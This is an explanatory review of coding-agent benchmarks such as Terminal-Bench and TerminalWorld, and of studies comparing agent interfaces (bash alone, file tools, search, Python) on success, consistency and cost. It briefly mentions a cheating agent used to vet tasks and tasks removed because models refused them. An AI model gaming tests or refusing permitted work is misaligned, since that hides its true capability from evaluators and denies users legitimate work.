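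Terminal-Bench's designers must write new tests for nearly every task, whereas τ-bench uses one comparison method for all of its tasks. But they don't have to write any tools. In the New Encrypt Command task, for example, the container holds an unfamiliar encryption program, and the agent has to learn the program's options from the built-in help.

The team also released Terminus, a simple agent for comparing models. Its only tool is a terminal session, to which it sends keystrokes. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, Terminus can easily use interactive programs, though this doesn't always help. When Terminus with GPT-4.1 had to build a Linux kernel, it installed the text editor `nano`, failed to operate it and gave up without trying another program.

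### A task that no short catalogue fits

The Raman fitting task from the first release shows what a benchmark loses if its designers replace the shell with predefined tools. A Raman spectrum records the intensity of the light a material scatters. The agent has to fit curves to two known peaks in a file of measurements. Scientists usually give peak positions in wavenumbers (waves per centimetre), but the file uses wavelengths in nanometres.

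A careful agent would look at the file and notice that the values don't fit the expected positions. It would convert them from wavelengths in nanometres to waves per centimetre by dividing 10⁷ by each value. It would then choose a curve, fit it to each peak and check that the results make physical sense.

In the published attempt, Terminus didn't convert the values and looked for the peaks at the positions it expected in wavenumbers. The fitting program still returned values, but they were nonsensical, with negative peak heights and extremely large widths. The agent wrote that it was checking the results but didn't notice the problem.

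If the designers instead provided `read_file`, `convert_units`, `fit_peak` and `write_result`, the agent could infer from `convert_units` that the units need attention, which is the main difficulty of the task. Without that tool, the model would have to convert a whole file of measurements in its own text. A single tool called `fit_raman_peaks` could handle the units itself, but then the task would only test whether the agent can call it.

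A tool that runs any Python code would avoid these hints, but Python can start other programs, so the agent would in effect have a shell. The designers could instead hide the relevant functions among hundreds of others, but they would then have to write and test a large scientific library, and agents could still use only the methods it contains.

Finding the right program is often part of the problem in TerminalWorld, a benchmark that Chu and colleagues derived from recordings of developers. In 55.3 percent of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised program that appeared in the reference solution. One task required a DjVu document. The container already had two suitable programs, `cjb2` and `djvumake`, but an agent spent 56 steps trying to build the file's binary structure by hand. If the agent had been given a catalogue of tools that included `djvumake`, it would not have had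 to find the program itself.

Not using the reference solution's program didn't necessarily cause the other failures, because successful agents often used different commands too. Across solved tasks, Chu and colleagues found that the agent and the reference solution shared a median of only 21.4 percent of the commands that either used. In one task, the reference solution used `ettercap` to extract login details from recorded network traffic, while agents used `tshark` and Python. A catalogue based on the human solution would have ruled out this equally good method.

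Romero Calvo and colleagues work at Scale AI, which contributed more tasks to Terminal-Bench 3.0 than any other organisation. They report that models carry out the right method well once they have it, but often choose a convenient method that doesn't fit the problem. Sometimes a model finds the correct solution, then rejects it after further reasoning. Scale sells evaluation data and gives no figures for these patterns, but the Raman attempt shows the same problem.

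### From version 1.0 to version 4.0

Terminal-Bench has changed as models have improved and users have found faults. The table combines the project's announcements with leaderboards, including *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark.

| Version | Released | Tasks | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 at launch | 52% (Warp's agent, June 2025) |
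| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 84.7% (GPT-5.5 in NexAU-AHE) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra in Codex) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 42.7% (Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 64.8% (Opus 5.5 in Claude Code) |

Merrill and Shaw explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (2025) that the team wanted harder tasks and had found problems in the old ones. One task was to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Harbor, released at the same time, is software that runs agents in many containers at once, for testing or training.

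For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In nine of them, something outside the container had changed. Eight others didn't provide enough time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In some, the instructions and tests disagreed: one task asked for a query in the PostgreSQL dialect, but its tests expected Spark SQL. The repairs raised most scores, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, gained the most, at 12.1 percent. After the repairs, every task was solved by at least one agent.

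Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old tasks with harder ones in seven domains. According to Terminal-Bench, agents now produce files such as chip designs, proofs for the proof checkers Lean and Coq, spreadsheets with financial and other calculations, musical scores and 3D models. Some tasks involve several connected containers or a graphics processor. Before accepting a task, the team tests it with leading agents, the reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat. Domain experts also check that the instructions match the tests.

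The new tasks separate models much better. The 4.0 scores in this table come from Snorkel AI:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

These six models' scores spanned 9.2 points on version 2.1 and 19.5 points on version 3.0. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points.

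Terminal-Bench 4.0 contains no new tasks. The team removed eight: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused, two with published solutions and two with other problems. It repaired 19 others and gave agents eight hours for every task. A change in the first digit of the version number now means that testers have to run the agents again. A change in the second means that they only have to rescore the saved results, and a change in the third means that the old scores remain valid.

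Fable 5 gained 10.7 points between versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the benchmark, although the model was the same. It had solved the equivalent of 25 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0. Even if it had failed all eight of the tasks that were later removed, removing them would have raised its score only to 25/66, or 37.9 percent. The rest of the gain must come from the repairs, the new limits, different run settings or chance. Sonnet 5 lost 2.2 points over the same update. Grok 4.5 lost 5.4, but it also ran in a different harness.

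Newer models have already surpassed these results. Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0 with 64.8 percent, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8 percent. The newest model on that leaderboard dates from 29 September 2026.

The team also works with scientists on Terminal-Bench-Science, a separate benchmark of research tasks. Version 0.1, released in late August 2026, has 70 tasks from the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering. Opus 5 had the highest score at release, 30 percent. A later list from Snorkel AI shows GPT-6 Astra at 68.1 percent.

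### One model in several harnesses

Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and harness, partly because some harnesses adjust how much the model reasons and testers can't control this. Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.5 at 84.7, 83.1 and 82.2 percent on version 2.0 in three harnesses. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, so these differences may be due to chance.

Chu and colleagues found larger differences on TerminalWorld-Verified, a set of 200 tasks that they checked by hand. They ran Opus 4.7 in four harnesses, including Terminus-2, the newer version of Terminus:

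| Harness for Opus 4.7 | Tasks solved | Without harness errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 62.5% | 64.8% | $63 |
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 60.7% | $105 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.0% | 59.8% | $57 |
| OpenHands | 45.0% | 57.3% | $371 |

In some attempts, the testing software failed before the agent could start, for example because a container took too long to load. Excluding these attempts reduces the gap between the best and worst harness from 17.5 to 7.5 points, so these failures account for more than half of it. Some of the remainder may be chance, since a score of 60 percent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference in cost is much clearer, with OpenHands costing nearly six times as much as Terminus-2.

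### Time and memory limits

Benchmark designers know roughly how much memory a booking function will use when an agent calls it. With a shell, the agent decides which programs to install and run, so a valid approach can fail because of limits on time or memory.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ones, and that up to 6 percent of tasks failed because of problems with the containers. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and an upper limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that enforced the limit less strictly.

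Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values to no limits. Success was 6 points higher without limits than under strict enforcement. The effect had two parts:

- Up to three times the recommended resources, container failures fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but success didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the rescued attempts would have failed anyway.
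- Between three times the recommended resources and no limits, container failures fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every rescued attempt had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would remain, so the extra resources must also have made new approaches possible.

One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some language models first install several large Python libraries. If the memory limit is strict, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other language models write the mathematics themselves with only Python's standard library, which works under a strict or generous limit. A strict limit therefore favours models that can work with little memory, while a generous one helps models that rely on tools that need more.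 Both abilities are worth testing, but a score can't be interpreted without knowing the limits.

SWE-bench was less sensitive, and scores on 227 tasks rose by only 1.54 points with five times the memory. Anthropic advises testers to publish both the guaranteed memory and the upper limit, and to choose them so that scores at the two settings differ only by chance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted this calibration method, and leading models now rarely run out of time.

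Even with identical settings, results vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1 are tied on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with scores between 57.9 and 58.2 percent. Their runs cost about $3,300, $600 and $6,200 respectively, so they differ more clearly in cost than in performance.

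### Hand-made tasks and everyday work

Chu and colleagues object that experts who write benchmark tasks tend to invent difficult puzzles unlike what people usually do in a terminal. Their benchmark, TerminalWorld, draws its 1,530 tasks from 80,870 recordings that users had shared on the website asciinema. They removed unsuitable recordings and had a language model infer the goal of each remaining one. Three of the researchers compared 150 of the tasks with the original recordings and judged 90.7 percent to be faithful.

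TerminalWorld compares its tasks with 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0. Of the 1,280 commands in TerminalWorld's reference solutions, 91 percent don't appear in Terminal-Bench's. Part of this difference is due to size, since TerminalWorld has six times as many tasks. But some common types of work, such as managing cloud servers and groups of containers, are also much rarer in Terminal-Bench.

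Across eight models, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. GPT-5.5 beat the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench, with nearly 83 percent to Kimi's 66.7, but trailed it on TerminalWorld, with 53.5 percent to Kimi's 57.5.

With only eight models, however, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be strong. The scores also came from different set-ups, because Chu and colleagues ran every model in Terminus-2 on TerminalWorld but used officially reported scores for Terminal-Bench. This difference probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's drop, since the model did no better on TerminalWorld in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

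TerminalWorld is also an imperfect sample of everyday work. Chu and colleagues note that most of the recordings are planned demonstrations, with little of the trial and error of ordinary debugging. They also excluded Windows systems, proprietary software and text editors such as `vim`. Their comparison shows that Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0 left out many common commands, but it doesn't cover the broader tasks of versions 3.0 and 4.0. To find out whether scores on hand-made tasks predict performance on everyday ones, researchers would need to run many more models on both, with the same harness and limits.

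## Six interfaces with the same capabilities, compared on bug fixing

When testers run one model in several harnesses, the harnesses usually differ in prompts and limits as well as tools. Xu and colleagues, at Purdue University, Microsoft Research and the University of Chicago, changed only the tools and chose sets that let agents do nearly the same things. Their experiment therefore largely isolates the effect of tool architecture, unlike *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares interfaces of unequal capability.

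### The interfaces

The baseline gives the agent only bash. Four other interfaces add tools to bash, and one replaces bash with Python.

| Interface | What the agent has | How it could do the same with bash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bash only | Bash | – |
| File tools | Bash and `search`, `view`, `str_replace` and `create` | `grep`, `sed` and `cat` |
| Natural-language search | Bash and a tool that takes a description and returns matching code | Repeated searches with `grep` and `find` |
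| Hypothesis tracker | Bash and a tool that records a hypothesis and the model's confidence in it | Writing the hypothesis in its own text |
| Scratchpad | Bash and a tool that accepts any text and confirms receipt | Writing the text in its own reasoning |
| Python only | Blocks of Python code | Running Python scripts from bash |

The search tool needed the most care because most such tools use a precomputed index, which would have added a capability. Xu and colleagues instead passed each query to a second copy of the same model, which looked for relevant code with ordinary bash commands. This gives the agent no new information, although it does benefit from the second copy's computation.

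The Python interface follows *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), in which every action is Python code. To check whether Python added capabilities, Xu and colleagues examined 100 actions from different models and trajectories, with help from Codex. Of these, 89 matched operations available in bash, and eight were test scripts like those that bash-only agents write and run. The other three contained broken code whose purpose was unclear.

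### The experiment

The tasks come from SWE-bench Live, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. It has the same kind of task as SWE-bench, but uses newer issues from more projects. Its first release had 1,319 issues from 93 Python projects, created between January 2024 and April 2025. People set up SWE-bench's test environments by hand, whereas SWE-bench Live uses an agent, so its developers can keep adding issues that models have not seen in training. Newer models may have seen the older issues. But a model that has memorised a fix can use it with any interface, so memorised fixes would reduce the measured differences between interfaces.

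Xu and colleagues randomly chose 25 projects and kept at most five issues from each, for a total of 65. They tested three models: Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted each issue ten times with each of the six interfaces, which gives 65 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 11,700 trajectories. They used hidden tests to determine whether each attempt succeeded.

### Similar success rates

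Each model solved a similar share of the issues with all six interfaces. Xu and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, without exact figures or confidence intervals, so the rates may still differ by a few points.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) reached the same result with newer models. They ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 100 SWE-bench issues and 93 computation tasks, three times each. The agents had their usual tools, bash without the file-editing tools, or a single tool that runs Python and bash code. For each agent and type of task, success rates with the three interfaces were within three percentage points of each other.

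A model's success rate can differ greatly between edit formats that can express the same changes. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, software developer Bölük (2026) inserted 180 small bugs into files from React, a JavaScript library, and changed only the format in which models had to write their edits. Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded in 6.7 percent of attempts with a patch format like that of Codex. It often failed to write a valid patch. It succeeded in 68.3 percent with a format that gives every line a short tag and has the model name the tags of the lines to replace.

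The agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment always had bash or Python, so they never depended on an unfamiliar format. Interfaces with the same capabilities therefore seem to give similar success rates only if the model can use each one competently.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Two interfaces with the same success rate can differ in how reliably an agent repeats a success. Xu and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same issue all succeed. They estimate it for each issue with the formula that Yao and colleagues used for τ-bench, then average over all issues.

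Suppose a model solves an issue in 8 of 10 attempts, a success rate of 0.8. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5, the probability that all five attempts succeed, is 56/252, or about 0.22. Pass^9 is 0 because any nine attempts include at least one of the two failures. Pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is 1 because only two attempts failed.

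Pass^k also depends on how successes are spread across issues. A model that solves each of two issues in half of its attempts has a success rate of 0.5 and a pass^5 of 1/252, or 0.004. A model that always solves one issue and never solves the other has the same success rate, but its pass^5 is 0.5.

Rankings by success and by consistency can therefore differ. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by success rate (58.3 percent) but second by pass^20 (46.9 percent).

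### File tools and consistency

The table gives pass^9 for each model and interface:

| Interface | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash only | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| File tools | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| Natural-language search | 0.032 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| Hypothesis tracker | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Scratchpad | 0.017 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Python only | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.252 |

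Only the file tools improved consistency for all three models, whether measured by pass^5, pass^7 or pass^9. Qwen, the weakest model, gained by far the most. With the file tools, its pass^9 was 4.7 times as high as with bash alone.

That ratio depends on a handful of issues. With ten attempts per issue, an issue adds 1 to the sum used to compute pass^9 if the model always solves it, 0.1 if it solves it nine times, and 0 otherwise. Combined with the pass^7 scores, this implies that Qwen with bash alone solved one of the 65 issues in all ten attempts and three others in nine. With the file tools, it solved six issues in all ten attempts and one other in nine.

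A slightly higher success rate could also have produced this gain. About ten more successes in Qwen's 650 attempts would be enough if they were all on the issues it already solved most often, and they would raise its success rate by only 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 1.8 points between identical runs on 500 tasks, so a 1.5-point difference is hard to detect.

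Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen and Kimi with 30 attempts per issue. Qwen's pass^9 rose from 0.027 with bash alone to 0.087 with the file tools, a factor of 3.2, down from 4.7 in the first comparison. Chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain this gain, but the repeat used the same 65 issues, so it didn't test whether the gain holds for others. Kimi again gained slightly, by the equivalent of about one issue in 65.

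The file tools may have helped by preventing small mistakes. With bash alone, Qwen made an average of 3.11 errors per attempt in operating its environment, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. Xu and colleagues sorted Qwen's errors into three types:

| Type of error by Qwen | Bash only | File tools |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that leave the program broken | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Malformed commands | 0.96 | 0.01 |
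| Wrong targets, such as a file that doesn't exist | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The increase in wrong targets may only mean that more of these mistakes were detected. Xu and colleagues suggest that the file tools check their arguments more strictly, while a shell command can fail silently.

They did not test whether fewer errors caused the higher consistency. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave agents structured tools for reading and editing code, and success did not consistently rise as errors fell. Two small Qwen models made fewer tool errors but solved few additional tasks. GPT-5-nano made 20 percent more errors, yet its accuracy rose by 20.8 points. It found the right code more often and attempted more edits, and its empty patches fell from 233 to 36.

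### Search and exploration

To measure how widely agents explored a project, Xu and colleagues compared the sets of files that they read in different attempts at the same issue. For two sets A and B, they used the Jaccard distance,

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If one attempt reads `target.py` and `test_target.py`, and another reads `target.py` and `config.py`, they share one of three files and the distance is 2/3.

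Natural-language search was the only interface that increased this distance for all three models. With it, the models also varied their searches more. With bash alone, they tended to repeat similar `grep` and `find` patterns across attempts, but they worded their descriptions for the search tool in many ways. The final patches hardly became more varied, so agents mostly read different files and then wrote much the same fix.

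Xu and colleagues also asked whether the additional files were relevant. They counted a file as relevant to an issue if at least three successful attempts with every interface had read it. With the search tool, agents read a larger share of the relevant files, but a smaller share of what they read was relevant:

| Model | Relevant files read, bash only | With search | Share of files read that were relevant, bash only | With search |
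|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 40.6% | 45.2% | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.8% | 60.1% | 93.9% | 84.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 64.3% | 91.9% | 81.6% |

Relevant files increased by 10 to 11 percent in relative terms, but this did not clearly raise success rates, perhaps because the agents also had more irrelevant code to read.

The amount of irrelevant code is uncertain because the definition of relevance is better for identifying useful files than useless ones. To check the definition, people judged 619 file reads by agents, with reference explanations from Codex. They considered 575 of the reads helpful and 44 unhelpful. Under the definition, 33 of the 44 unhelpful reads counted as relevant. Only 25 reads counted as irrelevant, and people had found 14 of those helpful, so some of what counts as noise in the table may have been useful.

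### Steps and tokens

Agents needed the fewest steps with Python. Xu and colleagues report savings of up to 41.6 percent in steps and 56.3 percent in tokens. They don't say which model achieved them, but the step figure fits only Qwen:

| Model | Steps, bash only | Steps, Python only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 77 | 46 | −40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 | −28% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 | −31% |

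Qwen was also the least consistent with Python. Its pass^9 was 0.002, so it failed at least once in ten attempts on each of the 65 issues. An operator who needs the same result every time would have to weigh this inconsistency against the lower cost.

Most of the token savings come from shorter trajectories, because the harness sends the whole history to the model at every step. Qwen received roughly 15,000 to 16,000 tokens of output from its environment per attempt with both interfaces. With Python, this output arrived in fewer, larger portions, so the harness resent the history less often.

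Bash can combine operations too, so the savings depend on what a model tends to write. In bash, Sonnet often rewrote a whole file several times before running it. In Python, it more often put the edit and the test in one action, so it got the test result sooner.

The file tools reduced steps and tokens for Qwen but increased them for the other two models. Xu and colleagues explain this by granularity, meaning how much work the model does in a single action. They split the bash commands into basic operations, such as reading a file or running a test, and counted how many each step contained:

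| Model | Operations per bash step | Steps, bash only → file tools | Input tokens, bash only → file tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 1.15 | 64 → 43 | 980,000 → 662,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | 56 → 59 | 950,000 → 1,141,000 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | 74 → 80 | 2,140,000 → 2,576,000 |

A model that composes commands can search for a function and print the surrounding lines in one action. With `search` and `view`, it needs two actions, and the harness sends the history twice. A model that already performs one operation at a time needs no extra actions when it switches to these tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that predefined tools make each action simpler but often require more actions.

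The explanation fits all three models, but three are too few to establish it. Qwen combined the fewest operations and also made the most errors, so Python may have saved it steps mainly because it had fewer mistakes to repair. The paper also reports different step counts for bash alone in its two comparisons, such as 77 and 64 for Qwen, and doesn't explain the difference. If the baseline is 64 steps, Python saves Qwen 28 percent instead of 40.

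Python isn't always cheaper than a full set of tools. In the experiment by Yang, Yu and Desell, the single code tool cut costs by 24.6 percent for Claude Code on computation tasks and by 19.9 percent for Codex on SWE-bench, compared with the cheapest alternative. For Claude Code on SWE-bench, it raised costs by 14.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Without Claude Code's usual tool for quick edits, the model had to write a script for every change and produced 40 percent more output. Sonnet's savings in the other experiment were relative to bash alone, which also lacked a quick-edit tool.

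### Tools for taking notes

The scratchpad and the hypothesis tracker made little difference. Scratchpad entries were often worded much like the same model's reasoning when it had only bash. The hypothesis tracker was meant to help models compare several explanations of a bug, but in most attempts they recorded at most one hypothesis.

These results are relevant to Live-SWE-agent, whose harness prompts the model after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more issues with this prompt, perhaps because it made the model reflect. The same model saw no similar gain from the scratchpad, which gave it a place to think but didn't prompt it to do so after each step. Reflection may help only when the harness requires it, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

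### Other coding tasks

Xu and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on 72 more tasks from 23 projects, with five attempts per task. Some tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, some asked for new features, and some were bugs whose descriptions included a stack trace (a list of the function calls that led to the error). To save money, they ran only Qwen and Kimi. Each cell of the table gives the number for Qwen first, then Kimi. All changes are relative to bash alone.

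| Tasks | Pass^5 with file tools, in points | Variety of files read with search | Steps with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original issues from SWE-bench Live | +5.9 / +1.4 | +18.6% / +21.3% | −31.4 / −17.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | +15.6 / +4.4 | +23.3% / +13.0% | −25.0 / −8.7 |
| New features | +8.4 / +4.2 | +2.7% / +0.6% | −40.3 / −25.0 |
| Bugs with a stack trace | +8.0 / 0.0 | +7.5% / +2.7% | −6.9 / −8.8 |

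Qwen became more consistent with the file tools on every set, so the first result was probably not specific to the original 65 issues. The evidence for Kimi is weaker, because its gains may come from one task in each of two sets. If the 72 tasks are split about evenly among the sets, one task changes a set's score by about four points.

The effect of search almost disappeared when agents had to add features. Python saved Qwen the fewest steps on bugs with a stack trace, where Qwen's use of input tokens rose slightly. A stack trace shows the agent where to look, so there may be less searching to combine into one action.

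All of these tasks involve changing existing code, and Sonnet 4.5, the only proprietary model in the study, was not run on the additional tests. The file tools improved consistency much less for both stronger models than for Qwen, so models that make even fewer errors in bash may gain very little. The experiment can't show how an agent would perform with the file tools alone, because five of the six interfaces also include bash and the sixth lets the agent run any Python code.

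## Predefined tools against bash alone in four models

The three models that Xu and colleagues tested solved about as many issues with bash alone as with bash and a few file tools, although the file tools made the weakest model more consistent. Fan, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with four other models in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Two did much worse with bash alone on at least one benchmark, and one did slightly better at about half the cost.

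### The two interfaces

Fan and colleagues wrote their own harness so that they could change one part of it and keep the rest. With the predefined tools, an agent can act on its environment in eight ways:

- `read_file`, `write_file` and `edit_file`
- `list_files`, `glob_files` (which finds files by name) and `grep_text` (which searches their contents)
- `web_fetch`, which downloads a web page
- `bash`

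The bash-only condition removes the other seven tools and keeps `bash`. Bash can do everything those tools do, so removing them changes the tool architecture without removing a capability. Agents in both conditions also have a tool for keeping a plan and one for retrieving old outputs that the harness has cut from the prompt, but neither changes files.

The models are three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 once with each interface, taking at most 300 steps per task.

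### Success and cost

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference:

| Benchmark | Model | Solved with tools | Solved with bash alone | Change in points | Cost per task, tools → bash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0* | $0.09 → $0.03 |
| | Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | $0.34 → $0.35 |
| | Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6* | $2.33 → $1.11 |
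| | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2* | $3.14 → $1.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1* | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| | Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | $2.22 → $2.75 |

Fan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that a model solved with one interface but not the other, and corrected for the number of comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, only the 30B model's loss is significant. Mistral Medium solved six more tasks there with bash alone than with the tools. This gain would pass the usual significance threshold only if, with bash alone, the model also solved every task it had solved with the tools, and even then only before the correction.

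The 550B model's gain on SWE-bench is significant, but it comes from a single run with each interface. Liu and Han (2026) show in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that such a result can lose significance when a second run is added. They ran one model twice in each of three harnesses on 445 SWE-bench tasks. In the first run, all three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, two harnesses differed by a significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The drops of 15 and 23 points in the table are much too large to disappear with a second run.

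Among the Nemotron models, bash alone looks better as size increases, on both benchmarks. But strength and size don't determine which interface suits a model. Mistral Medium had the highest SWE-bench score of the four with the tools and lost the most without them. Qwen3Coder-30B, a small model in Xu and colleagues' experiment, lost little or nothing.

### Calls to tools that no longer exist

To find out why the scores changed, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of the agents' actions. On a sample of 200 trajectories, its labels matched human annotators' labels about 94 percent of the time.

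With only bash, the smallest Nemotron model often called tools it didn't have. For example, the harness can't carry out a call to a missing `read_file` tool, even though the command `cat` would display the same file. On Terminal-Bench, 66 percent of the model's bash-only attempts ended after such calls, and the average attempt shrank from 71 steps to 15. On SWE-bench, 75 percent of its bash-only attempts ended without an edit to the project's code, compared with 28 percent when it had the tools. Its bash-only attempts were cheap mainly because they ended early.

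Fan and colleagues attribute these calls to habits from training. However, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the 30B model, lists training examples from two shell-based harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus, as well as from harnesses with more tools. Unlike mini-SWE-agent and Terminus, Fan and colleagues' harness makes the model call a function named `bash`, and this format may have led the model to act as if other functions were available too.

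The 30B model also gave up early for reasons unrelated to tools. When Fan and colleagues restored the tools but removed the planning tool and its instructions, it solved 13.6 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, and 69 percent of its attempts ended without an edit. Its low bash-only score is weak evidence of how well it writes shell commands, because in many attempts it stopped before writing the ones the task needed.

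### Fewer and larger actions

The 550B model used the shell to do more in each action. Its average number of calls on SWE-bench fell from 98 with the predefined tools to 67 with bash alone, while the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54. It also returned less often to files it had already edited, 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6.

On Terminal-Bench, the model's median attempt took 31 actions with bash alone, compared with 47 with the predefined tools. The share of actions that wrote code was 27 percent with bash alone and 16 percent with the tools. Among actions that wrote files, 76 percent created or replaced a whole file with bash alone, compared with 51 percent with the tools, where the model more often made a series of small changes.

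The tools' rules cause some of the extra calls. The harness rejects an edit with `edit_file` unless the agent has first read the entire file with `read_file`. If the agent changes the file through bash after reading it, it has to read the file again before it can use `edit_file`.

All four models returned less often to edited files when they had only bash, but this doesn't mean they all worked more efficiently. The 30B model returned less often because most of its attempts ended before the first edit. The 120B model averaged more steps with bash alone, 101 instead of 77 on SWE-bench and 96 instead of 70 on Terminal-Bench. Only the 550B model wrote much larger edits with bash alone.

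### Attempts that end before an edit

Mistral Medium left the project's code unedited in 164 of its 500 bash-only attempts on SWE-bench (32.8 percent). In about half of those 164, the agent never got beyond looking for the relevant code. With the predefined tools, it left the code unedited in six attempts.

GPT-5.5 also identified the stage at which each failed attempt first went wrong. With the tools, Mistral Medium failed 157 tasks and never found the right file in about 25 of them (16.0 percent). With bash alone, it failed 273 tasks and never found the right file in about 113 (41.4 percent). Failure to find the file therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the 116 additional failures, and incorrect patches account for most of the rest.

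Mistral Medium solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with bash alone than with all the tools, so it isn't generally bad at using bash. Fan and colleagues explain the contrast with SWE-bench by how the model worked when it had all the tools. It used bash for 72 percent of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40 percent on SWE-bench, where it made an average of 31 calls per task to the other tools, compared with 13 on Terminal-Bench. Removing those tools therefore disrupted its usual way of working much more on SWE-bench. This explanation is plausible, but a preference for `read_file` doesn't explain why a model that can use `cat` and `grep` would stop without changing anything.

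### What changed besides the tools

The predefined tools include two checks that edits made through bash don't get. Before an edit, the harness checks that the agent has read the file and that nothing has changed it since. After an edit to a Python file, the harness looks for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports, and shows the agent what it finds. Fan and colleagues also had to rewrite the instructions for the bash-only agents. They list all of these differences as confounds and describe their result as the effect of the complete interface.

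The harness's edit checks could affect results, as SWE-agent's syntax check seemed to for GPT-4 Turbo. But they can't explain most of Mistral Medium's losses, because those attempts went wrong before the model made an edit that the harness could have checked. The 550B model did at least as well without the checks.

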